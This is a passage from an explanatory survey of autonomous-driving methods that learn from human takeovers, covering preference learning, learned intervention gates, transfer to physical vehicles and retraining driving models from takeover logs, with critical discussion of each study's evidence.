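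The *preference horizon*, the number of predicted situations that receive the label, can't be very large. Suppose the car drifts towards a barrier and the human steers gently to the left. A tenth of a second further along the predicted path, gentle steering is still about right. After a full second, the car might be almost touching the barrier, and the right response would be to steer hard and brake. The program would still label gentle steering as the right response there, because it has only a record of what the human did at the start.

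Cai and colleagues prove that, for a small enough β, the gap between the human's performance and the policy's grows at most in proportion to

√(training error + label error) + coverage error.

Coverage error measures how much the situations in the preference data differ from those that the policy reaches when it drives alone. A longer horizon lowers this error by adding more of the dangerous situations, but it raises the label error because the human's action fits those situations less well. The theorem doesn't determine the best horizon, so the researchers found it by experiment. In MetaDrive, success rose as the horizon grew from two steps to four, or 0.4 seconds, and eventually fell at longer horizons. They chose six steps for one of their robot-arm tasks, so the best value depends on the task.

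Most of the experiments predicted the path by running the simulator ahead, which isn't possible on a real road. A simpler version used a bicycle model of the car and assumed all other traffic stood still. Its success rate was 78%, compared with 81% for the full version, so the method doesn't seem to need a perfect prediction in MetaDrive. Fast traffic would be a harder test of the assumption that other cars don't move.

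### The same methods with a person and with a program

Cai and colleagues ran their comparison once with human supervisors and once with a trained network. The humans were five students with driving licences and gaming experience, who used a gamepad in the MetaDrive sessions. The network had been trained for 20 million steps, and a fixed rule made it take over for one second whenever the predicted path included a crash, a road departure or very slow driving.

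The copilot and imitation methods with takeovers trained for 10,000 steps, except Predictive Preference Learning, which had only 6,000 with the program. Each trained policy then drove 50 times without help. In Ensemble-DAgger and Thrifty-DAgger, the program requests help.

| Method | Human steps | Success after human training | Program expert steps | Success after program training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
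| Predictive Preference Learning | 2,900 | 0.76 ± 0.07 | 1,200 | 0.80 ± 0.04 |
| Proxy Value Propagation | 4,900 | 0.46 ± 0.08 | 2,500 | 0.56 ± 0.07 |
| Thrifty-DAgger | 3,200 | 0.45 ± 0.04 | 2,900 | 0.49 ± 0.07 |
| Ensemble-DAgger | 3,800 | 0.36 ± 0.11 | 3,200 | 0.41 ± 0.08 |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 5,200 | 0.23 ± 0.10 | 2,700 | 0.33 ± 0.11 |
| HACO | 6,300 | 0.11 ± 0.05 | 2,600 | 0.36 ± 0.15 |
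| Expert Intervention Learning | 6,900 | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 3,900 | 0.11 ± 0.06 |
| Behavioural cloning | 20,000 | 0.00 | 20,000 | 0.12 ± 0.04 |

When a person acted as the expert, Predictive Preference Learning had the highest success rate and the lowest takeover rate, at 29%, and a session took about 12 minutes. When a program acted as the expert, the trained policy came close to the expert's own success rate of 0.83.

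Every method did better with the program than with people, although the human drivers were better at the task, with a success rate of 0.95. The program applied the same rule every time and never got tired or reacted late. HACO gained the most, reaching 0.36 with the program and 0.11 with people, who had to drive 63% of the time. A study that uses only a scripted expert can therefore make a method look much more practical than it is.

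HACO's low score with people also reflects the test conditions. It trained for only a third of its original training time, and it had failed completely with a gamepad in Peng and colleagues' study. The short training may have lowered the other methods' scores too, so the table mainly shows how fast each method learns.

In further tests with the program, Predictive Preference Learning had a success rate of 81% with both losses, 42% with cloning alone and 4% with the preference loss alone. The preferences account for much of the gain, but the policy still needs real examples of human driving. In the tests with people, the dots on the screen may also have helped by showing the human where the car was going.

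The comparison is less informative about safety because its tables give success, return and route completion, but no collision data. Cai and colleagues tested the method only in simulation and assumed that the human always knows and performs the best correction.

### Counting the drivers behind

All the methods so far evaluate the car on its own progress and safety, or on what its supervisor does. A car that brakes sharply for every possible danger may satisfy the supervisor while slowing the traffic behind it. *HAIM-DRL* (2024) keeps HACO's three terms and subtracts a fourth, which estimates how much the car's future actions will disturb the vehicles behind it.

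For each action, the program predicts the followers' average speed a short time later, using a standard model of how drivers adjust their speed to the vehicle in front. The printed formula is

disturbance cost = 1 − e^(−(predicted speed − current speed)).

The program applies this penalty only when the car's acceleration exceeds a threshold, so small adjustments incur no penalty. As with takeovers, another network estimates the total expected future penalty. A designer can change the penalty's weight to favour either the human's preferences or the flow of traffic.

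Taken literally, the formula rewards the car for slowing its followers down. The cost is 0.63 if they speed up by 1 metre per second and −1.72 if they slow down by the same amount. The stated aim is to discourage sudden braking, so the code may use a different sign from the paper or measure acceleration differently. Anyone building the method from the printed formula would need to check this first.

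In the experiment, a human driver with seven years' experience supervised the car in MetaDrive with a steering wheel and pedals. Over three runs, the driver controlled an average of 7,759 of the 30,000 steps, a takeover rate of 26%. A session took about 65 minutes.

| Method | Violations in training | Violations per test drive | Disturbance rate | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAIM-DRL | 29.84 ± 10.25 | 0.76 ± 0.28 | 0.0023 ± 0.0007 | 0.85 ± 0.03 |
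| HACO | 30.05 ± 10.89 | 0.78 ± 0.85 | 0.038 ± 0.008 | 0.83 ± 0.07 |

HAIM-DRL's extra term cut the disturbance rate to about a sixteenth of HACO's with no visible loss of safety or success. However, the following vehicles were simulated, and the training penalty used a model of the same kind of driver. HAIM-DRL was therefore trained on something close to the test measure, while HACO wasn't. We can't tell from this whether real drivers behind the car would notice an improvement.

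GAIL, an imitation method, had an even lower disturbance rate of 0.001 because its car drove too little to disturb much traffic. It reached its destination on only 3% of drives.

A separate research group, with a different driver, got the same success rate for HACO as the original study. Both used a steering wheel and 30,000 steps. This makes it less likely that the original figure was a fluke, and more likely that HACO's failures elsewhere came from the input device, the training time or the settings.

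### Letting the program call for help

Predictive Preference Learning is human-gated, so people in its tests had to watch all 10,000 steps, though they drove for 2,900. If the program could detect when a human should take over, the person could do something else the rest of the time.

EnsembleDAgger's doubt measure was an early attempt at this, but unfamiliar situations and dangerous ones aren't always the same. Cai and colleagues show this in two MetaDrive trajectories. When the car in front turned suddenly, the human thought a takeover was necessary, but the doubt measure didn't predict it. On a later curve, the doubt measure indicated a need for help although the human was satisfied with the driving.

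Their method, the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM), instead learns the gate from the human. It starts with ordinary human-gated drives. A network then learns to score the human's actions −1, and to score the novice's actions +1 when they differ from the human's by more than a set amount. These signs are the reverse of Proxy Value Propagation's because a high score here means the human would probably intervene. The backward rule spreads the scores to earlier steps, so AIM can request help before the novice makes a mistake.

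When the score for the novice's action exceeds a threshold, the program requests help. The human then drives until the novice's proposed action is close to the human's. If the novice proposes (0.1, 0.5) for steering and pedals and the human chooses (−0.3, −0.4), the squared difference is 0.16 + 0.81 = 0.97, and the human keeps driving. If the novice then proposes (−0.2, −0.4), the difference falls to 0.01, which could be low enough for the novice to take control again. As the novice improves, fewer of its actions get the +1 label, and the program requests help less often.

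Cai and colleagues report a 40% improvement over Thrifty-DAgger in takeover cost and learning efficiency. They call their experiments "expert-in-the-loop", which can also mean a scripted expert, so the 40% doesn't by itself measure time saved for a person.

The table above has better evidence about human drivers, though for older methods. Thrifty-DAgger's policy succeeded about as often as Proxy Value Propagation's, with 3,200 steps of human driving instead of 4,900. In principle, Thrifty-DAgger's human driver could also have ignored the other 6,800 steps. But the two methods train their policies differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gate. Predictive Preference Learning, which uses a human gate, did much better than both.

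A gate also has to allow for people who give poor help when called. Agent-gated shared autonomy, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, trains its gate for such people. This is sensible because two ways of using human help in the Hug-DRL results led to worse policies than no help at all.

The greater danger is that the gate fails to request help when it should. If a session contains 50 dangerous moments and the gate detects 90% of them, the human never sees the other five. An attentive person acting as the gate would catch most of these moments, and each one would become a training example. In AIM, a missed danger produces no human label, and the learner receives no reward or collision signal either. The gate can therefore keep making the same mistake, and its falling request rate will look like progress.

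In a simulator, five missed dangers lead to at most five restarts, which may be worth accepting to save a person several hours. In a car, a safety driver would have to watch the road throughout, because nobody could rely on the gate to detect every danger. The gate could still save work for a separate expert driver, but if one person did both jobs, that person would need to be almost as attentive as without it.

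## Moving from the simulator to a physical vehicle

Nearly all the copilot results so far come from simulators. Some groups have tried their methods on physical vehicles, but they describe very different experiments in similar words. In *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration*, for instance, Li and colleagues report "real-world road tests in complex traffic conditions", which could describe a policy that learned on the road or one that learned in a simulator and only drove on the road afterwards. Shi and colleagues call one phase of HiL-OBC "online deployment", although they deploy the policy in the CARLA simulator.

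### Four kinds of evidence

HG-DAgger's use of a test car is an example of training in a real car among simulated obstacles. The policy can receive exact information about these obstacles, and hitting one does no damage.

Training on a physical vehicle in real surroundings removes the simulator's protection. The sensors can miss a cyclist, people on the road react to the car, and the untrained policy makes its worst mistakes while controlling a real vehicle. But this training is also the most direct way to show that takeovers can teach a policy to drive in traffic.

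When researchers train a policy in simulation and then test it in a vehicle, training ends before the car moves. A good drive shows that the policy can handle real sensors and steering. Since nobody tried to train the policy by taking over on the road, the drive doesn't show whether that could have worked.

Researchers can also train a policy on road logs and test it in reconstructed scenes, as Ren and colleagues did. The retrained policy then drives only in a simulator.

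What a study transfers from the simulator to the vehicle also matters. It might transfer the trained *policy*, which keeps everything it learned in simulation, or only the *training method*, in which case a new policy has to be trained from scratch on the vehicle. It might also reuse just the *interface*, such as the format of the policy's inputs or the controls that a human uses to take over.

### Using a takeover to end an episode

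*Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) trained a policy in a real car in the same year as the HG-DAgger experiments. The policy earned a reward for forward speed, and the episode ended when the safety driver took over, so the total reward depended on how far the car got before a takeover. Unlike in HG-DAgger, the policy did not learn from the safety driver's steering, which only brought the car back to the centre of the lane for the next attempt.

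The only training signal from a takeover was that no more reward would follow, and the value function carried this signal back to earlier steps. With a discount of 0.9 per step, a reward ten steps ahead counted for about 35% of its full size, and one thirty steps ahead for about 4%. The steps just before a takeover therefore got low values, while the values of much earlier steps hardly changed.

The researchers first built a simulator of country roads and used it to choose the learning settings. In the simulator, the policy learned to follow a lane from camera images within ten episodes. They also found that continuous steering commands gave a smoother drive than a fixed set of commands, and that ending episodes conservatively led to a better policy.

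The real car was a Renault Twizy, a 500 kg two-seat electric vehicle, with one forward-facing camera on the roof. It drove on 250 metres of private road. An episode also ended if the car went faster than 10 km/h. The training method and its settings carried over from the simulator, but the policy started from random parameters.

| Policy | Training episodes | Training distance | Training time | Takeovers in the test |
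|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | – | – | – | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | – | – | – | 11 |
| Learned from raw images | 35 | 298.8 m | 37 min | 1 |
| Learned from compressed images | 11 | 195.5 m | 15 min | 0 |

The compressed images came from a *variational autoencoder*, a network that reduces each picture to a short list of numbers from which it can roughly rebuild it. Compression had made little difference in the simulator, but on the real road, which was visually much more complicated, the policy with compressed images needed less than a third as many training episodes as the policy without compression.

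A policy of driving straight ahead led to 11 takeovers, so the car clearly learned to follow this road. But the test was short. For the two untrained policies, the reported distance per takeover matches a single pass along the 250-metre road. If the trained policy also drove the road once, the calculation used earlier for HG-DAgger gives an upper limit of about 12 takeovers per kilometre. Kendall and colleagues also report only the best result for each type of policy.

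They expected the approach to become less efficient as the policy improved, because a better driver causes fewer takeovers and takeovers are the learner's only source of correction. They also warned that a policy rewarded for avoiding takeovers might avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right in Britain. Methods that also use the human's actions get more information from each takeover.

### Copilot training on small robots

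In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) used human interventions to train policies from scratch on two small robots. Their method, PVP4Real, extends Proxy Value Propagation by also training the policy to imitate the human directly.

The two robots were a four-legged Unitree Go2 and a four-wheeled delivery robot from Coco Robotics. The delivery robot had to get through a corridor 20 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, past obstacles and people, using colour and depth images. In a second task, each robot followed a person at a distance of about 4 metres in an empty car park. A ready-made detector drew a box around the person and the policy received the box's position and size, so it didn't have to recognise the person from an image.

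A human supervised each robot and took over with a joystick. The robots made five decisions a second, and training lasted 2,000 steps, or just under seven minutes of driving. Computing and hardware delays stretched this to as much as 15 minutes. Peng and colleagues then ran 20 trials of each sub-task and compared the results with those of behavioural cloning trained on about 2,000 steps of human demonstration.

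| Sub-task | Behavioural cloning | PVP4Real |
|---|---|---|
| Moving straight ahead | 25% | 100% |
| Avoiding static obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Avoiding a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Stopping for a person who suddenly appears | 60% | 100% |

The cloned policy got stuck in unfamiliar positions, such as facing a wall, and sometimes made an emergency stop when nothing was in the way. In the car park, it differed most from PVP4Real when the person walked off at a right angle to the four-legged robot, a situation missing from the training demonstrations. The cloned policy failed every time, while PVP4Real always succeeded. The researchers explain that the person rarely left the camera's view in the demonstrations, so the cloned policy had no examples of how to find them again.

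Twenty trials are enough to show differences this large, but a policy that succeeds in all 20 could still have a true success rate as low as 86%. The researchers don't report repeating the training on the robots, so we don't know how often a 15-minute session would produce a policy this good.

The robot experiments provide evidence from training in real surroundings, and the training method carried over from the group's earlier work in MetaDrive, but the tasks were much easier than driving. When the researchers tested PVP4Real in MetaDrive, they used 40,000 steps, twenty times as many as on the robots. A slow delivery robot can also stop almost immediately when it is in trouble, but stopping a car in moving traffic creates a new danger.

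### H-DSAC: learning on campus roads

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, trained an unmanned ground vehicle on the campus roads of Tianjin University, among pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. Their method, Human-Guided Distributional Soft Actor-Critic (H-DSAC), learns from takeovers without a reward, and on the vehicle it began with an untrained policy.

H-DSAC uses Proxy Value Propagation's target scores of +1 and −1, but its network predicts a range of possible scores, in the form of a bell curve with mean Q and standard deviation σ. For a human action, each update moves the mean towards +1 in proportion to

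(1 − Q) / σ².

If Q is 0.5 and σ is 0.5, this equals 2. If σ is 1, it equals 0.5. An error therefore leads to a larger correction when the network predicts a narrow range. The researchers argue that a policy can handle uncertainty better if it learns both the average outcome and how much outcomes vary.

In MetaDrive, this change improved results modestly. After 50,000 steps, H-DSAC had a success rate of 0.83 ± 0.05, compared with 0.80 ± 0.03 for Proxy Value Propagation, a difference well within the variation between runs. The improvement in safety was clearer, with 0.31 violations per test drive for H-DSAC and 0.65 for Proxy Value Propagation. The human drove for about 30% of the steps with either method.

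The campus vehicle carried lidar, radar, a camera and a navigation system that tracked its position. The policy received the vehicle's speed, its position and heading relative to the centre of the lane, 240 distances to nearby obstacles, and the next 30 checkpoints along the route with instructions such as "turn left". It used these inputs, not the raw sensor data, to control steering and acceleration ten times a second. The human could take over by pressing a button or using the steering wheel and pedals.

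The vehicle drove continuously under supervision for 100,000 steps, with no division into episodes. Li and colleagues describe this as about two hours, but at ten steps a second it is 2 hours and 47 minutes. The times below also assume ten steps a second.

| Training steps | Driving time | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10,000 | first 17 minutes | Highly random driving and frequent takeovers |
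| 10,000 to 40,000 | 17 to 67 minutes | Takeover rate fell; the vehicle drove straight, but at an uneven speed |
| About 50,000 | 83 minutes | Takeover rate rose sharply in more complex traffic |
| 60,000 | 100 minutes | Takeover rate fell again |
| 80,000 | 2 hours 13 minutes | The vehicle could complete the route without a takeover |

The takeover rate rose at about 50,000 steps, when the researchers introduced more complex scenes with pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. It had been low just before then partly because the conditions were easier, so the takeover rate alone would have made the policy look better at 40,000 steps than it was.

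After training, the vehicle drove the whole training route. It turned left while avoiding a pedestrian, stopped for another who was crossing, and made a sharp turn. The researchers then tested it on a second route, where it steered around an obstacle, passed a stationary vehicle and got through an intersection with heavy traffic. They describe these three manoeuvres but don't say whether the vehicle completed the second route without a takeover.

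The published account omits much of the information needed to judge the result. It doesn't give the make of the vehicle, its speed, the length of either route, the number of test drives or the number of people who supervised it. It includes a graph of the takeover rate, but not the total number of takeovers or the number of collisions or near misses during training. Without the speed, we can't convert the training time into a distance. The vehicle would have covered about 28 kilometres at 10 km/h and about 83 kilometres at 30 km/h.

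The main limitation is that there was only one test drive. A policy that completes only half of its drives would still complete a single test drive half the time, so one success is weak evidence of reliability. No other method was tested on the vehicle, so the experiment can't show that H-DSAC learns faster on a real road than HG-DAgger or ordinary behavior cloning would. It does show that a policy can learn a campus route from takeovers in less than three hours, which is an important result.

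Li and colleagues kept the training method and much of the interface from MetaDrive. They converted the lidar detections into the same 240 distances that the simulator provides, so the policy could use nearly the same kind of input on the vehicle as in simulation.

### Training in simulation before driving a car

In *Q-Advantage Integrated Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) moved the trained policy itself from the simulator to a physical vehicle. Their method is in the same family as Hug-DRL and PHIL-TD3, and Jingda Wu, who led the work on those two, is a co-author. All three methods keep a reward and use the estimated advantage of the human's action over the policy's.

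Wang and colleagues combine the values from several networks to make that estimate more reliable. Suppose one network gives a bad human action an advantage of 0.9, while two others give it 0.1 and −0.4. A method that used only the first network would strongly favor copying the action, but the average of the three is only 0.2. The combined estimate affects both how the policy is trained and which stored steps are replayed. The aim is for the policy to learn from a few imperfect human demonstrations at first and explore more as training goes on.

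The researchers tested the method on three safety-critical driving tasks. They report that it was 167% more sample-efficient than standard reinforcement learning. If this means the method learns 2.67 times as much from each step, it needs about three eighths as many steps. They also report that it performed 14% better than a leading human-guided method.

The researchers used two techniques to prepare the policy for a real car. *Domain randomisation* varies the simulated conditions during training, such as the lighting, textures or handling of the car, so that the real world is more likely to resemble something the policy has already encountered. They call the other technique *semantic denoised remapping*. A semantic image labels each part of the view as road, vehicle and so on. Semantic images from a simulator and a real street look much more alike than ordinary images do. As the name suggests,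 the technique cleans up the labels from the real camera and converts them to the format the policy learned from.

Wang and colleagues report that the policy then drove a real autonomous vehicle successfully, but their abstract doesn't give the speed, distance, number of drives or number of takeovers. The 167% and 14% figures describe learning and performance on the training tasks, not how well the car drove. The real drive supports only the claim that a policy trained this way, without human takeovers on the road, can control a physical car after the image conversion.

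### Bringing the road into a simulator

With road logs, the transfer runs the other way, from real traffic to testing in simulation, so researchers don't have to wait for the same rare event to happen again. Cao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Driving Policy Continual Learning With One-Shot Disengagement Case*, designed a policy that improves after a single disengagement. They point out that writing a new rule for every case takes a lot of engineering work, and that the rule may conflict with the car's other functions. *DTCCL* (2025) describes a system for buses that creates many variations of each disengagement by changing how the surrounding traffic behaves.

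In the simplest kind of reconstructed scene, called *log replay*, the other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does. If the tested car brakes where the original car didn't, the vehicle behind may drive into it. The other vehicles also can't respond by yielding to the tested car or taking advantage of its hesitation.

*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replayed 500 short recordings from Waymo's data set, 400 for training and 100 for testing. It also created harder versions of the scenes by changing the other vehicles' paths, which made those vehicles more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in just ahead of the tested car.

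In their method, called SAGE, a program decides when an expert takes over. It predicts the next moments of driving and calculates

fear = β × predicted risk of a safety violation + (1 − β) × uncertainty.

With β at 0.5, a risk of 0.4 and an uncertainty of 0.2 give a fear of 0.3. The expert takes over if fear is above a threshold, which falls when the program's recent predictions have been poor. On a familiar road the threshold might be 0.4, so a fear of 0.3 would leave the policy in control. On an unfamiliar road it might fall to 0.2, and the same fear would trigger a takeover.

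In the 100 test scenes, SAGE's policy collided in 8.8% of ordinary replays and 13.2% of the harder versions, compared with 21.2% and 43.8% for standard reinforcement learning (SAC). These are averages over five training runs, so they are more reliable than most of the results on physical vehicles. But no human took over in this experiment, because the expert was another trained policy, and only the traffic recordings came from real roads.

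Hu and colleagues also tested SAGE on a physical ground vehicle, so their study contains two of the four kinds of evidence. The collision rates above come only from the simulated part. No Waymo car drove in the simulator experiments that use Waymo's recordings.

### What had to change on the vehicle

MetaDrive records the exact position of every object, so the 240 distances it gives the policy are correct. On the campus vehicle, those distances depended on a program that detected obstacles in the lidar data, so they could be wrong. If the program misses a pedestrian, the policy receives the distances of an empty road, and the human's braking becomes a misleading example, as it can in HG-DAgger.

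The campus policy also required the centre of the lane and the positions of the next 30 checkpoints. Somebody has to prepare this information for each route, including the second one. The test on the second route therefore provides some evidence of how the policy handles new bends and new traffic, but not of whether it could drive on a road without this information.

Camera images are harder to match between a simulator and a street than lists of distances are. PVP4Real avoided the problem by learning only from real images in the corridor, where 2,000 steps were enough. Kendall and colleagues also learned from real images but had to compress them to learn quickly. Wang and colleagues' policy had learned from simulated images, so they had to make the real ones look similar. This moves some of the risk to the program that labels the image, because the policy can't avoid a cyclist the program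 has labelled as road.

Speed and delay matter more on a physical vehicle than in a simulator. If the car takes 0.2 seconds to respond to a command, it travels 56 centimetres before responding at 10 km/h and 2.8 metres at 50 km/h. The safety driver's reaction time adds to this. If the driver takes one second to react and the car then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, reaction and braking together take about 3.5 metres from 10 km/h and about 33 metres from 50 km/h. Kendall and colleagues' speed limit therefore made the safety driver's job much easier. The H-DSAC study doesn't report the vehicle's speed, so it is difficult to tell how demanding the supervision was.

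As in HACO, random variation in the policy's actions makes the vehicle harder to supervise. Kendall and colleagues adjusted this randomness so the real car moved roughly as the simulated one had. They describe a trade-off between covering many situations and keeping the safety driver comfortable, since smaller, shorter variations are easier to anticipate.

Taking over can mean different things in a real vehicle. In the Twizy, the safety driver could use the steering wheel or pedals, switch off the automation or press an emergency stop. Any of these was enough, because the program needed only a signal that the episode was over. H-DSAC needs the human's steering and acceleration, so an emergency stop would provide little information about how to steer around an obstacle.

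People sometimes take over when the policy has done nothing wrong, as they do with driver-assistance systems. Kendall and colleagues often had to interrupt an episode because another driver wanted to use the road. They added an "undo" command that deleted the episode and restored the policy to its earlier state. Li and colleagues describe no such command for the campus vehicle. Every takeover there gave the policy's action a target of −1, so taking over just to let somebody pass would have marked good driving as a mistake.

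## Updating driving models from takeover logs

Most of the policies described so far started training with little or no driving ability, and people had to help them often. A production car comes with a model that can handle most traffic, so any one driver rarely provides a useful takeover. Letting the model learn while it drives would also be risky, since a bad update could affect a customer's next journey. Engineers therefore collect takeovers from many cars, retrain a copy of the model on a server, and then install the new version.

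Updating a driving model from takeover logs is *post-training*, the further training of an already competent model on a smaller, targeted data set. The models are usually *end-to-end driving models*, in which one network turns camera or lidar input into a planned path or control commands. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that developers still mostly use feedback offline, as a fixed data set for a single round of training.

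When a model learns only from old logs, it doesn't drive during training, so nobody can correct its new mistakes. The logs record what the old model did and how a person responded, but that person may have taken over too late or unnecessarily.

### Why copying the log isn't enough

Ren and colleagues used logs from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. The model in these cars combines seven camera views with lidar. Ten times a second, it generates 32 candidate paths for the next six seconds and picks one. The car follows the start of that path until the next plan is ready.

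Navigation problems, such as failing to follow a planned right turn, accounted for 35.8% of the raw takeovers, lane changes for 33.5% and obstacle avoidance for 22.3%. The researchers removed recordings with missing sensor data or gaps in the car's path. This left 11,162 takeovers, each with 30 seconds of driving before it and 30 seconds after, and about four million usable frames. The filter didn't remove late or unnecessary takeovers, so the training method had to handle them.

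The simplest method is direct imitation. For each moment in the log, the model learns to plan the path that the car followed over the next six seconds. Three seconds before a takeover, the first half of that path is the old model's mistake and the second half is the human's correction, so the new model learns to make the same mistake and correct it late.

### Moving a correction earlier

The first step of the method is to create versions of the recorded path in which the human's correction starts sooner. If positions are measured from where the car is now, then

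shifted position after s seconds = recorded position after (s + Δ) seconds − recorded position after Δ seconds.

Δ is the size of the shift. Ren and colleagues use five shifts, from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds in steps of half a second.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, and a pedestrian is standing 45 metres ahead at second 27 of the recording. The human takes over at second 30 and brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The table shows the recorded path from second 27 and the same path shifted by two seconds.

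| Second of the recording | Recorded distance | Distance with a 2-second shift |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0 m | 0 m |
| 28 | 10 m | 10 m (braking starts) |
| 29 | 20 m | 18 m |
| 30 | 30 m (takeover, braking starts) | 22 m |
| 31 | 38 m | 22.5 m |
| 32 | 42 m | 22.5 m |
| 33 | 42.5 m | 22.5 m |

The recorded car stops 2.5 metres from the pedestrian. With the shift, it stops 22.5 metres away, which is safe but may be further than necessary. A half-second shift would leave 7.5 metres, and the longest shift would leave 27.5 metres. The right shift depends on the scene, so the method needs some way to choose it.

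Starting the correction earlier also moves its starting point, for this car 20 metres back along the road. That does no harm if the correction is to brake, but a car that turns 20 metres before a corner will hit the kerb. In two of the four cases that Ren and colleagues illustrate, a right turn at night and a sharply curved ramp, some of the shifted paths left the drivable area. Ren and colleagues treat the shifted paths only as candidates, whereas Bi and colleagues' backtracking, an earlier way to compensate for slow human reactions, trains on every label it edits.

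One check rejects a shifted path if its starting speed differs from the car's current speed by more than 5 metres per second, or its heading by more than 30 degrees. At second 29, for instance, the real car would be travelling at 10 metres per second. A shift of 2.5 seconds would copy the human's driving from second 31.5, when the car had slowed to 4 metres per second, so the check rejects this path and a random variation of the recorded path replaces it. A two-second shift starts at 6 metres per second and passes, although the car couldn't follow it exactly because no car can lose 4 metres per second instantly.

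### Adding and scoring alternatives

If the takeover was unnecessary, so is an earlier correction, so the method also includes the model's own 32 plans as candidates, with three random variations of each. Each variation multiplies the plan's forward distances by one factor and its sideways distances by another. For example, if a plan goes 40 metres forward and 2 metres to the left, factors of 0.75 and 1.5 change it to 30 metres forward and 3 metres to the left, so the car drives more slowly and leaves more room. With the five shifted paths and the recorded one, this makes 134 candidates for each moment.

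A second network, the *scorer*, learns to rate these candidates from the model's internal representation of the scene. The first of its two training losses trains it to give the highest score to the candidate closest to the recorded path. The recorded path itself is excluded, because choosing it would be trivial. This loss has full weight for ordinary driving and for human driving after a takeover, but a tenth of that weight for the six seconds before a takeover, when the recorded path is a poor guide.

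The second loss applies only to those six seconds:

loss = ln(1 + e^(score of recorded path − average score of alternatives)).

The average over the alternatives gives more weight to high scores. If that average is 1, the loss is about 1.31 when the recorded path scores 2 and about 0.31 when it scores 0. The scorer thus learns from this loss that a path with a takeover is probably worse than the alternatives, but it has to learn which alternative is best from the driving used in the first loss.

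Many other methods train on pairs in which the human's action is ranked above the model's. Ren and colleagues avoid this because the car replans every tenth of a second and never drives a full six-second plan, so the log doesn't record how the rejected plan would have ended. The recorded path may also contain a late correction. When they trained the scorer on such pairs in addition to the first loss, the final driving model passed 76.31% of the test scenes, compared with 81.39% for their own version.

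When a driver takes over for no good reason, the second loss lowers the score of the recorded path even if the driving before the takeover was fine. However, the model's original plan is among the candidates, so the scorer can still choose a similar path.

The researchers tested the scorer on 15,202 frames of expert driving without takeovers. Over six seconds, the paths it chose were an average of 1.56 metres from the expert's, compared with 1.75 metres for a scorer trained on the first loss alone and 3.76 metres for a set of fixed rules. The best available candidate was 0.33 metres away, so the scorer could have chosen much closer paths. The test covers only ordinary driving, so it doesn't measure how well the scorer chooses between corrections before a takeover.

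### Replacing targets and retraining the planner

The method replaces a training target only if the moment is within the six seconds before a takeover and the best candidate scores more than 0.1 above the recorded path. If the recorded path scores 1.25, a best candidate scoring 1.30 would not replace it, but one scoring 1.45 would. In a sample of training batches, this rule replaced 34.39% of the targets before takeovers.

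Ren and colleagues then retrained the parts of the driving model that propose paths and choose between them, and froze the rest, including the parts that detect objects and map the road. For each scene, training moves the closest proposal nearer to the target and teaches the model to select it. The scorer isn't needed in the car, so the updated model takes no more computing time than the old one.

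Replacing targets selectively seems to help. When the researchers removed both conditions from the replacement rule and replaced a target whenever any candidate scored higher during automated driving, the share of replaced targets rose to 77.87% and success fell from 81.39% to 79.36%. The difference is about 12 of 591 scenes, so the evidence is modest.

### Results in reconstructed scenes

For the tests, the researchers rebuilt 596 scenes from takeover logs that they had kept out of training. They used *4D Gaussian splatting*, which represents a recorded scene as small coloured blobs that change over time, so the scene can be rendered from new viewpoints. The simulator produced new camera and lidar data as the tested car moved. A car passed a scene if it met a set of automatic checks, including avoiding collisions with other road users, obstacles and kerbs. Hardware problems ruled out nine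 scenes, leaving 587 for the main comparison.

The table gives success rates for three of the models, with counts calculated from the reported percentages. In a bypass scene, the car has to get around an obstacle while oncoming traffic limits its room. In a meeting scene, it has to deal with an oncoming vehicle.

| Type of scene | Scenes | Deployed model | Direct imitation | Ren and colleagues' method |
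|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 245 | 86.94% (213) | 84.90% (208) | 92.65% (227) |
| Meeting | 57 | 61.40% (35) | 78.95% (45) | 82.46% (47) |
| Bypass | 49 | 40.82% (20) | 38.78% (19) | 51.02% (25) |
| Junction | 189 | 67.72% (128) | 74.07% (140) | 77.25% (146) |
| Unprotected left turn | 47 | 42.55% (20) | 63.83% (30) | 72.34% (34) |
| All | 587 | 70.87% (416) | 75.30% (442) | 81.60% (479) |

Direct imitation helped overall, which suggests that even unedited takeovers are useful, but it made the model worse at cut-ins and bypasses. This fits the researchers' argument that copying late or unnecessary takeovers can damage skills the model already had. However, the losses were only five cut-in scenes and one bypass scene, and training the same model again might produce changes of that size by chance.

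The full method passed 37 more scenes than direct imitation and did better in every category. The next-best method, at 77.34%, used the scorer directly as a reward for the planner rather than to edit the training targets. A program that adjusted the recorded paths with predefined cost functions reached 71.89%, hardly better than the deployed model. This program did slightly better than Ren and colleagues' method in meeting scenes, where oncoming vehicles are easier to predict.

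Further tests suggest that the result depends heavily on the settings. With only the three shortest shifts, up to 1.5 seconds, success was 75.93%, about the same as for direct imitation. Adding shifts of 2 and 2.5 seconds raised it to 81.48%. The researchers report no tests with longer shifts, so we don't know whether 2.5 seconds is the best limit. Success fell to 73.23% without the random variations of the model's plans, and to 78.62% with five variations of each plan instead of three. These tests used the same benchmark as the main comparison, so if the researchers also chose their final settings on it, the 81.60% is somewhat optimistic. They give one figure for each version and don't report how much it varies between training runs.

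The tests use log replay, so the other vehicles can't respond to the tested car. This matters especially here because the method teaches a car to react sooner than the original car did. Some of the measured successes and failures may be artefacts of the replay.

All the scenes come from takeovers, but the deployed model passed 71% of them without help. Some of those takeovers may have been unnecessary. In others, the human may have stepped in for a reason that collision checks don't cover, such as a missed turn. Because the benchmark contains only takeover scenes, it can't show whether the update made ordinary driving worse. Ren and colleagues report no road test of the updated model, although they say manufacturers could deliver such updates to cars over the air.

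### Staged takeovers with a program as the expert

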